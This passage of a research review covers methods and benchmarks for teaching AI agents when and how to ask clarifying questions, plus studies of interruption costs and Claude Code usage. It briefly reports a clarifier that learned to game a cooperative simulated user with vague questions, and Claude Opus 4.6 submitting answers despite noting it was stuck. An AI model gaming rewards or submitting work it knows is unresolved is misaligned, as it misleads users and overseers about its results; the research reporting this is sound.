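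Suppose ten people ask for a command to delete old logs, six of them meaning the web server and four the mail server. A direct answer for the web server scores 0.6, while a clarifying question that everyone can answer could score 1.0. If all ten meant the web server, both would score 1.0 and the direct answer would win. The experiments used short factual questions. The method raised F1 for the final answers by 4–5% on three small models, compared with ordinary preference training.

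CollabLLM looks further ahead. Its reward for a reply m is

MR(m) = E[ R(h + m + f | g) ]

where h is the conversation so far, f is a simulated continuation and g is the user's goal. E means an average over possible continuations. R combines three things: how well the final result matches a reference solution, another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, and a penalty for length. During training, the model sees only h and proposes several replies. A second model plays the user for the next few turns after each of them, and the training makes the replies with the highest rewards more likely.

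One of the paper's examples shows how looking ahead changes the scores. A user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model asks about the details first. A judge that scores only the immediate reply for helpfulness gives the wrong function the higher score. Scoring the immediate result against the reference solution gives both replies zero, because one is wrong and the other contains no function yet. The question gets a much higher score only when the reward includes the next two or three turns.

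Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on document editing, programming and mathematics. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the same model given a prompt that encourages questions. The absolute gains were smaller. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%.

After training on programming, the model also asked for clarification much more often on a different task, answering questions about a passage, but it was only somewhat better at telling when it should ask. It asked about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

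### Rewarding what the answer reveals

Looking ahead to the end of a task is expensive, and the final result doesn't show which question helped. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward each question for what the user's answer reveals. They train a separate small model, the clarifier, which works alongside an agent that handles customer requests with software tools. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the history and either stays silent or asks one question. A simulated user answers, and the clarifier earns

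R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

G is a written description of what the user really wants, L is its length in tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), x is the history, Q is the question and A is the answer. P is the probability that the clarifier's model assigns to G. The reward is positive if Q and A make G more predictable, negative if they make it less predictable, and zero if the clarifier asks nothing.

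In their worked example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. If the clarifier asks whether the customer still wants the exchange, the customer repeats what they have already said, and the average log-probability of the goal falls from −3.26 to −3.32, a reward of about −0.05. If the clarifier asks for the payment method, the customer gives the gift card number and the average rises to −2.62, a reward of about 0.65.

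They trained the clarifier on 500 retail conversations and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with five different models as the agent. Average success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one, which asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier more than four times the size asked 2.6 questions per task and left success slightly lower, at 23.0%. The subtraction in the formula was also necessary for training. With one of the agents, success was 15.4% without a clarifier and 17.8% with the full reward, but fell to 12.8% when training rewarded only the probability after the exchange. That agent reached only 18.0% even when the user gave every detail at the start, so most of its failures had little to do with missing information.

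Unlike the value-of-information rule, this reward doesn't account for the stakes. It averages over every token in the goal, so learning a long gift card number can raise the reward more than learning a short but crucial limit, such as "not the mail server".

### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

A model can be good at choosing when to ask and still ask a useless question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a training method that rewards each skill separately, in addition to rewarding a correct final answer. The model sees a request with some background material and can think, ask up to three questions, or answer.

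The reward for how to ask is called counterfactual information gain:

IG = log P(y | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(y | same conversation with the reply removed)

Here y is the correct final answer and P is the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to it. Training limits IG to between −0.5 and 2.0, then multiplies it by 0.3.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table lists both 2018 and 2019. The trained model asks which period the user means. A prompted model asks for "more context", learns nothing and gives a wrong figure. The following numbers are invented to show how the reward works. Suppose the fixed copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.20 without the user's reply:

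| The user's reply | Probability with the reply | IG | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the year | 0.80 | ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 | 0.42 |
| Restates the request | 0.21 | ln(0.21/0.20) = 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Names the wrong year | 0.10 | ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69, limited to −0.5 | −0.15 |

The reward for deciding when to ask depends on whether the request is labeled ambiguous. If it is, the model gains 0.3 for asking at least once and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is labeled clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing extra for answering directly.

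Li and colleagues removed the rewards in turn, except the one for a correct answer, on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The F1 in this table measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one.

| Rewards for asking | Answer F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and how | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| When only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| How only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
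| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The reward for how to ask applies only once the model has asked something, so the model has to learn to start asking from the reward for when to ask. Asking on 26% of clear requests is still a lot, because only about 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, about three in five of the conversations in which the model asks don't need a question. The same method did much better with Gemma-2-9B, which asked on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

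Scoring with a fixed copy also seems to matter. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions, answer F1 fell to 0.607. Deng and colleagues also scored with the model in training, but its reward rose steadily, so the risk may depend on the rest of the set-up.

### Which missing facts are worth asking about

CIGAsk's requests usually lack one detail, such as a year. A bug report can lack several, and some matter much more than others. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) sorted the gaps in 112 badly underspecified bug reports into six categories. They then had GPT-5 rewrite complete reports with one to three categories of information missing, and gave 700 of the rewritten reports to a coding agent. The agent solved 43.8% of the tasks with the complete reports and 23.7% with the rewritten ones.

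To compare the categories, they trained a statistical model to predict success from the information each report contained. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the facts behind it, to measure how much each category mattered. Scaled to add up to 1, these values became the weights in the training reward:

| Type of information | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of the trained model's questions |
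|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong, such as an error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the fix | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

It makes sense that error messages rank first, since they often point to the file where the program failed. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order only as indicative. They also argue that the facts people most often omit are not the most valuable ones. That claim is shaky because the paper's table of categories lists error information as missing from 65% of reports, while its discussion gives that figure for expected behaviour. If the table is right, error information is both the most valuable category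 and the one most often missing.

A question also has to be one the user can answer. The paper counts a question as answerable if the answer is missing from the shortened report but present in the full one. Comparing answerable questions with unanswerable ones produced four pieces of advice:

- Ask for evidence the user can share, such as an error trace, rather than for the program's internal order of execution.
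- Ask for a precise value, such as the Python version, rather than the "optimal" version.
- Ask for something small, such as a ten-line script that shows the bug, rather than a description of the whole system.
- Ask for something the user can do or observe, such as running a test, rather than what would happen if they rewrote the code.

They used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads a bug report and writes all its questions before a separate agent starts work. It first learned from 3,000 examples. In a second stage, it wrote sets of questions, and another model scored each set on four points, in order: whether the report already answered the questions, whether they were generic or repetitive, whether the user could answer them, and how heavily their categories were weighted. A set that failed an early check got no reward, so the model couldn't score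 well by asking for facts already in the report.

On 250 shortened reports, the agent solved 22.4% of tasks with no questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's. It solved 41.6% with the full reports, so CLARITI's questions recovered about three quarters of the performance lost by shortening them. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three tasks and could easily be chance. Its stronger result is that it asked fewer questions, 3.0 per task compared with GPT-5's 5.1. When one report described stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example and version numbers. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting software that few users would know about.

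Even after training, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, about the same as GPT-5's. Removing the answerability check from the reward cut the agent's success rate to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller GPT-5 nano had almost the same share of answerable questions as this weakened version (34%) and asked twice as many questions, yet the agent solved 29.6% of tasks with its help.

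### Simulated users with an answer key

All these methods rely on simulated users who know what they want before the conversation starts and patiently answer whatever they can. A model trained this way may learn to extract a hidden specification instead of helping a person work out what they want.

Deng and colleagues saw a crude version of this in early experiments. Their simulated user was so cooperative that it answered any vague question by revealing the next part of its goal. The clarifier soon learned to keep asking things like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" These questions earned high rewards but did not work in more complex cases. The researchers replaced the simulated user with a stricter one that answered vague questions with "No, that's all." They went back to the cooperative version for the final tests, so the results are weak evidence of how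 the clarifier would handle a curt or confused person.

CIGAsk's simulated user is also strict. It is instructed to answer only what the model asked, keep replies under 20 words and push back on vague questions. But it has the exact intended meaning of each request, and the training depends on it answering correctly. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in this role with a small model, only one of the eight replies they checked by hand matched the intended meaning. The model trained with it asked on 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%. A somewhat larger model gave correct replies in all eight cases and worked nearly as well as GPT-4o. Unreliable answers can therefore train a model to ask less often, and real users also misread questions and misremember facts.

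In the CLARITI experiments, the answer key also determines which questions count as good. A user could run a test and report the result, as the paper recommends, but in training, a question asking for this counts as unanswerable unless the original report already included the result.

An undecided user is a harder problem, because the reward depends on a correct answer that may not exist yet. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old log files, and the recorded goal is to delete everything older than 90 days. The agent asks whether anyone might need the files for an audit. A real user might realise that the auditors will want them and decide to archive them instead. A reward based on the recorded goal would probably penalise that question, since the answer makes deletion less likely. The simulated user's goal is fixed, so this change of mind never happens in training. Such rewards can teach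 an agent to ask for missing facts, but they give it little reason to offer alternatives or question the goal.

The best evidence against this objection comes from CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues tested with 201 real people. Each participant started with only a rough idea and wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants using CollabLLM rated their satisfaction 17.6% higher and spent 10.4% less time than those using the untrained model. One praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", but another complained that it asked for information they had already given.

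So a model trained with simulated users who have fixed goals can still help people who are partly undecided. Some of the benefit may come from the part of CollabLLM's reward that favours interactive conversations, which Deng's and Li's methods lack. The study design also suited a model that asks questions, because participants had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant and couldn't take the first draft and leave.

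## What asking does for task success

Most studies of whether questions help an agent finish its work use the same test. The experimenters take a task that agents can solve and remove some of the information. They give the complete version to a simulated user, who answers the agent's questions. Then they compare success on the complete request, on the shortened request with nobody to ask, and on the shortened request with a user who answers. A useful summary is the share of the lost success that questions win back:

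recovery = (success with questions − success without) / (success with complete request − success without)

An agent scores 0 if its questions don't improve its performance, and 1 if it performs as well as it would have with the complete request.

This design measures the effect of better information rather than persistence, because the agent that asks ends up with more information than the one that doesn't.

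### Building software for a client

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent reads an incomplete request and some starter files, asks a simulated client as many questions as it likes, and then builds the software with no further contact. Another model checks the client's replies before the agent sees them. A task counts as solved only if the software passes all the acceptance tests, which check that it does what the client wanted.

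Li and colleagues tested nine models with questions allowed, and ran two of the weaker ones in all three conditions:

| Model | No questions | Questions | Complete requirements | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

Some of this gain probably comes from the tests running every agent's program in the same way, which requires particular inputs and outputs. The agent learns some of those details only from the client, and a sensible program with the wrong output format would fail. But the agents learned more than the format, because they also improved by 30 and 38 points on a separate set of questions that asked them to explain what the client wanted.

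The agents' instructions also told them to clarify such details, so the experiment shows how much answers help agents that ask, but not whether the agents would have asked without being told to.

When allowed to ask questions, GPT-6 Astra solved 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 60%. The margins of error are about nine points either way, so the order is uncertain. Astra helped write the tasks, the tests and the reference solutions, which may have favoured it. Astra didn't attempt the tasks with complete requirements, so it's unclear how many of its 33 failures came from missing information rather than difficult programming.

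### Overlooking the gap

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether agents notice missing information, ask good questions about it and use the answers. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out most of the code and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report.

When the instructions required questions, all six models solved significantly more of the bugs with summarised reports than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These ratios are higher than the recovery formula would give, because they include bugs the agent could have fixed without asking. For example, an agent that solves 40% without questions, 50% with them and 60% with full reports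 reaches 83% of its full performance but recovers only half of the 20-point loss.

In another experiment, the agent received either the full report or the summary and chose whether to ask questions. The neutral prompt said only that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, while the strongest one said that questions were critical to success. An agent that asked at random would make the right choice half the time.

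| Model | Right choice, neutral prompt | Right choice, strongest prompt | Asked about full reports, strongest prompt | Didn't ask about summaries, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 76% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 51% | 4% | 94% |
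| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Qwen never asked, Llama asked about nearly everything under the strongest prompt, and DeepSeek asked less as the prompts encouraged asking more strongly. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed any that an agent asked after reading the code for a while. All six models are from 2024 and 2025, and only Claude Sonnet 4 came close to being reliable.

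Agents can do worse when a task describes an important fact vaguely than when it leaves the fact out. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model pick out important facts in long agent tasks and then delete them or make them vague. On office tasks with nobody to ask, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% when a fact was missing and 19% when a phrase such as "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that the vague phrase encourages a confident wrong assumption, while an obvious omission may alert the agent.

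Some gaps only become visible once the work has started. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh et al., 2026) contains 300 tasks built around such gaps, half programming and half database queries, with three to five gaps in each. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" seems clear until the agent looks through the racing database and finds no definition of "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about only 11% of the gaps when it had to work from the request alone, compared with 63% when it could explore the database.

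The simulated user in this benchmark reveals a fact only if the agent's question targets it, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps it successfully asked about.

| Model | Database, complete request | Database, had to ask | Gaps found | Programming, complete request | Programming, had to ask | Gaps found |
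|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the agents lack judgment about when to ask, not the ability to do the work. The high scores on complete requests support that. But small lapses also lower scores sharply on this benchmark, because an agent has to fill every gap in a request to pass. If a task has four gaps and the agent has a 62% chance of finding each one independently, it finds all four in only about 15% of attempts. Many everyday requests have a single gap or can be met with a nearly right result, so an agent that scores 38% here may do much better on them.

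Agents also failed after noticing that information was missing. A language model judge sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs and seldom detected that anything was missing. However, in 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that the judge classed as alignment problems, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

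Training can improve how well a model asks questions. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more of the held-out tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking about programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than where one kind of request tends to be vague.

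### The software around the model

The program that runs a model as an agent, often called a harness, gives the model its tools and standing instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tested several widely used harnesses on HiL-Bench tasks. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. These rates were low partly because some harnesses strongly discourage or even block questions once the agent has started to implement a plan.

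Trinh and colleagues then wrote detailed instructions on when and how to ask and added a second tool for asking. Codex rose to 53%, but Claude Code only to 15%. A blunt warning that it must ask or it would fail, combined with a ban on inferring answers from the existing code, raised Codex's average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code tended to find an answer in the code instead of asking, so the ban helped it more than the warning did. Even with the best instructions, every harness did much worse than it did with complete requests.

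Every task in this test has several gaps, so pushing an agent to ask questions is nearly always right. On ordinary tasks, the same instructions would probably produce many needless questions, particularly if the agent isn't allowed to rely on what it reads in the code.

Dividing the work among several agents may also help. In *Ask or Assume*, a multi-agent system resolved 69.4% of underspecified programming tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

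It's less clear how well the newest models notice hidden gaps. In early June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 27.7%, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 24.3%. Those scores predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, Astra settles routine gaps from context and asks only when the answer might affect the result. In Codex, it can ask the user a question and keep working on the parts of the job that the answer won't affect. This is OpenAI's own description, not a test result, but Astra was one of the two models that gained most from each unit of the user's attention in the interruption-budget tests. It's too early to assume that it overlooks gaps as often as the models from early 2026.

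### Research reports that answer a different question

A program usually passes or fails its tests, but a deep research agent, which searches the web and writes a long report with citations, can answer a vague query with a good report on the wrong subject. For example, if someone wants to know which countries adopted home delivery of HIV drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic but doesn't mention the pandemic, the agent may write a careful account of home delivery of these drugs in general.

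*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong et al., 2026) began with queries that three junior researchers had rephrased after reading an agent's answer. In 176 cases, the final query contained information missing from the original. Of these, 45% added limits such as a time period or a population, 37% added a precise technical term, and 33% added preferences about the answer, such as what to compare.

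Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing benchmarks. They gave both versions to DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two fairly small models trained for research, and to GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. A judge model scored each report against the needs expressed in the complete query. Leaving out limits or technical terms lowered the scores significantly for most agents and benchmarks, while leaving out preferences usually lowered them less.

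For the two agents that gave explicit citations, however, the share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for did not change significantly, even for the vaguest queries. A reader who checked the sources would therefore find few problems, even in a report that did not address what the user wanted.

This may be because agents given a vague query filled in the missing details with what they had learned in training. Their search terms contained fewer of the user's words and more words that had not appeared in the query, earlier searches or the documents found so far. The agents also found more new documents but made no greater use of them in later searches.

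Most of the time, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that had noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating an assumption is harmful because, as Wen and colleagues point out, agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious and overlook it when the likely meaning is easy to guess.

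The two specialised models outscored GPT-5.4 on complete queries, but their scores fell more when queries were vague, perhaps partly because they started higher. The study left out commercial research products that don't reveal their searches. It also had no simulated user to answer the agents' questions, so it measures how much vague queries lower scores but not how much of that loss asking would recover.

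### Poor questions

An agent can notice that information is missing and still ask poor questions about it. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, Llama 3.1 asked an average of 2.6 questions per bug, often very general ones such as whether any workarounds existed, and got less information than any other model. DeepSeek asked about code details that the person reporting the bug was unlikely to know. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked about the behaviour the user had seen. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six, judging by how far the answers changed a numerical representation of the task.

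Pu and colleagues studied questions in a wider range of work, using 285 tasks from which facts had been deleted. The tasks come from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (software tool use), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs). A simulated user answers questions about the deleted facts and tells the agent to use its judgment about everything else.

A language model then checked the questions for faults. The most common was packing several questions into one. It found at least one fault in the wording in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, compared with 45% for Gemini 3 Flash. Yet GPT-5.2 gained more from asking on all three benchmarks. Compound questions may do little harm in the test because a patient simulated user can answer them in full, but a busy person might answer only the first part.

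Failing to ask about the right thing appears to matter more. The judge found that agents had asked too little in 26% of all runs with questions, but in 48% of the ones that failed. The judge might have been more likely to find fault with failed runs, so the link could be weaker than it appears.

### Asking too much

Asking more questions often adds little to task success. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. GPT-5.2 also asked more questions in those runs, so it asked roughly twice as many overall. Yet each model solved 32 more tasks out of 100 than it had without questions.

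Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when the user's time seems more valuable. They added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and counted its questions over 300 runs. Without questions, the agent's average score for partial progress was 39.3%, and the last column shows the gain over that score.

| What the note said about the user | Questions | Gain in points |
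|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting with the agent to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent responded sensibly to the notes, asking an average of 0.99 questions per run when the missing fact was essential and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the user was busy. With a waiting user, it asked 80 more questions than with no note but gained only 2.3 more points. With a busy user, it asked 62 fewer questions and gained 6.6 fewer points, so it must have dropped some useful questions along with the unnecessary ones.

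Whether that was a good trade depends on how much a question disrupts the user, which the score didn't measure. It is probably worth interrupting even a busy user to ask whether to delete last year's audit records. An agent following the note about the busy user could still ask that question, but only if it realised that a mistake was likely.

### Misusing the answer

An agent may also ask a good question, get a correct answer and fail to act on it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found an example in Qwen 3 Coder. After the user told it which files to change, it wasted effort by searching the code again and finding the same files. It solved 52% of the bugs for which it had received the file locations and 55% of the others, but the two sets contained different bugs, so the answers may not have caused the difference.

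SWE-Clar can distinguish misunderstanding the client from failing to build what the client asked for. After the conversation with the client ends, Li and colleagues start two runs from the same record. The agent builds the software in one run and answers questions about what the client wants in the other (512 questions across the 100 tasks). The runs are separate because a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" would alert the agent to a rule it might have missed.

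Agents usually understood what the client told them. Once the client had fully explained a requirement that was hidden at first, agents gave wrong answers about it in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the model. When an agent described a requirement correctly, its software passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when the description was wrong.

Small failure rates add up over a whole job. If a job has five requirements and the agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it meets all five only 59% of the time. That helps explain how GPT-6 Astra could score 87.5% on the questions about requirements but complete only 67% of the jobs.

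In the LHAW tests, the judge decided that GPT-5.2 had misinterpreted the user's response in 30% of the runs where the model asked questions, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 also asked more questions, and more complicated ones, so it had more answers to interpret.

### When asking yields little

Asking has little effect on success when the agent can find the missing fact itself, such as a file location it can search for. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the bugs where it had asked for and received file locations, and 38% of the rest. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. Again, these are different sets of bugs, but the smaller gap makes sense if newer models are better at searching code. Some questions therefore stop being worth asking as agents improve.

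Other gaps are harmless. Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each shortened task and called the gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if only some succeeded, and benign if all succeeded. They also removed cases where deleting a fact had created a different task. For instance, without the ages, "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes a clear request for all users, which an agent has no reason to question.

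On MCP-Atlas, nearly all the benefit came from the outcome-critical gaps:

| Type of gap | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, no questions | With questions | GPT-5.2, no questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 14% | 70% | 14% | 76% |
| Divergent | 30 | 73% | 77% | 53% | 63% |
| Benign | 20 | 90% | 100% | 95% | 85% |

The scores without questions in the first row are low partly because a gap had to cause failures to count as outcome-critical, so the scores with questions are more informative. On the benign gaps, a ten-point change is only two tasks and may well be chance.

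Whether a gap is critical also depends on the agent. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks with outcome-critical gaps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% without asking questions and 48% when it could ask, while GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 71%. Without asking, GPT-5.2 solved none of these tasks but all of the others, which suggests that Pu and colleagues used its runs to classify the tasks. If so, some of its improvement could be luck, because an agent that has failed a task three times may succeed on another try even without new information.

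Finally, an agent can have all the information it needs and still fail because the task is too hard for it. On TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 completed only 54% of the tasks in the outcome-critical group when it had the full request, compared with 7% when the fact was missing and 20% when it could ask. Across all the models and types of gap on that benchmark, asking questions raised average success from 30% to 37%, while complete requests raised it to 66%. The two models that received complete requirements in SWE-Clar still failed on 25% and 29% of the jobs, and they could not have learned how to write the code by asking the client.

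## When users welcome questions and when they are annoyed

Even a useful question can annoy the person who must answer it. Suppose an agent is clearing out old log files while the user works on a budget, and it asks how far back it must keep them. The user has to read the question, remember what the auditors said, choose a cutoff and then find their place in the budget again. The first three steps might take half a minute. Getting back into the budget can take much longer, and the agent never sees that delay.

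A question interrupts users only if they have turned to something else. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. After 45 seconds, most users are probably still watching. But in early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and a question after that long will often reach someone busy with other work.

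### Getting back to interrupted work

Much of the evidence on recovery from interruptions comes from programmers, who are also among the heaviest users of agents. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks*, analysed recordings of 10,000 sessions by 85 programmers. The programmers were active again within a minute of an interruption in only 10% of sessions, and they started editing without first looking at other parts of the code in only 7%. According to a later summary of this research, Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted*, a programmer takes 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code again after resuming work. Some of that time probably goes on reading that the programmer would have had to do anyway.

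Brief messages seem to disrupt work less. Ma, Huang and Leach (2024), in *Breaking the Flow*, had 20 computer science students write, read and review code while short messages popped up on their screens and people came into the room with questions. Two of the messages, an invitation to another experiment and a question about when the student could meet, appeared to come from the lead researcher. Each added an average of 164.5 seconds to a code-reading problem. An advertisement and a survey reminder had no significant effect on these problems.

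The sample was small, and the identical figures for two different messages could be a copying error in the paper. Interruptions also added the most time to the easiest problem and hardly any to the hardest, the opposite of what one might expect. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites the experiment for how long people took to recover from interruptions, but it measured only the total time on each problem.

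*Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023) describes a diary study in which engineers said they could stay absorbed in their work if an interruption was easy to deal with or quick to answer. The interruptions that broke their concentration tended to be unrelated to the task or to need a longer shift of attention. A question about the file a programmer is editing may therefore be much less disruptive than the same question about a job they handed over an hour ago.

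A model of memory helps to explain why. Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues (2018), in *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects*, use one in which each piece of information has an "activation", which determines how easily it comes to mind:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has used the information and T is the time since they first learned it. An interruption adds to T without adding to n, so activation falls. If a programmer worked out a plan ten minutes ago, a ten-minute interruption doubles T and lowers activation by 0.35. If they worked it out two hours ago, the same interruption lowers it by only 0.04. A competing task also makes the plan harder to recall, but only if it requires the person to keep information in mind, which answering a simple message may not.

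The formula implies that interruptions do the most harm early in a task. In the same study's survey of 132 developers, 69% agreed that early interruptions hurt their performance, compared with 38% for late ones. But work logs from 17 other developers did not show this pattern. The stage of the task made a significant difference only in deployment (putting software into use), where late interruptions were more disruptive. An agent therefore can't rely on a simple rule about asking early or late in the user's own work.

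### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic used Claude to sort about 500,000 Claude Code sessions by the complexity of the user's goal, then counted how often the agent asked for clarification and how often the user interrupted it. Both became more common as goals became more complex, but the agent's questions increased faster than the user's interruptions.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification a little more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic doesn't state the ratio of questions to interruptions in the text, but a blog post by Cosmic, a software company, says that on the most complex goals Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

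Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To fill in technical background or correct Claude | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
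| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague request. It stopped far more often to offer a choice of approaches, which gives it a larger part in setting the task. In nearly a third of the human interruptions, people supplied context or corrections. In some of those cases, the agent might have gotten the same information sooner by asking.

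The records don't show whether users welcomed the questions. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features could also affect the counts. Plan Mode, for example, has Claude work out a plan with the user before it changes anything. The increase in questions with task complexity is encouraging, because complex requests probably leave more undecided, but an agent that asked at random points during long tasks could produce a similar increase.

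Users' behaviour shows more about what they tolerate. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code carry out every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Experienced users apparently prefer to step in when something goes wrong rather than approve every step.

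This comparison also has limits. People who dislike the tool may stop using it, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, so some experienced users may just have had more time to change the setting. Automatic approval removes only approval requests, and a user who is tired of confirming every command may still want the agent to ask clarifying questions, such as which server to clean.

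### What developers say they want

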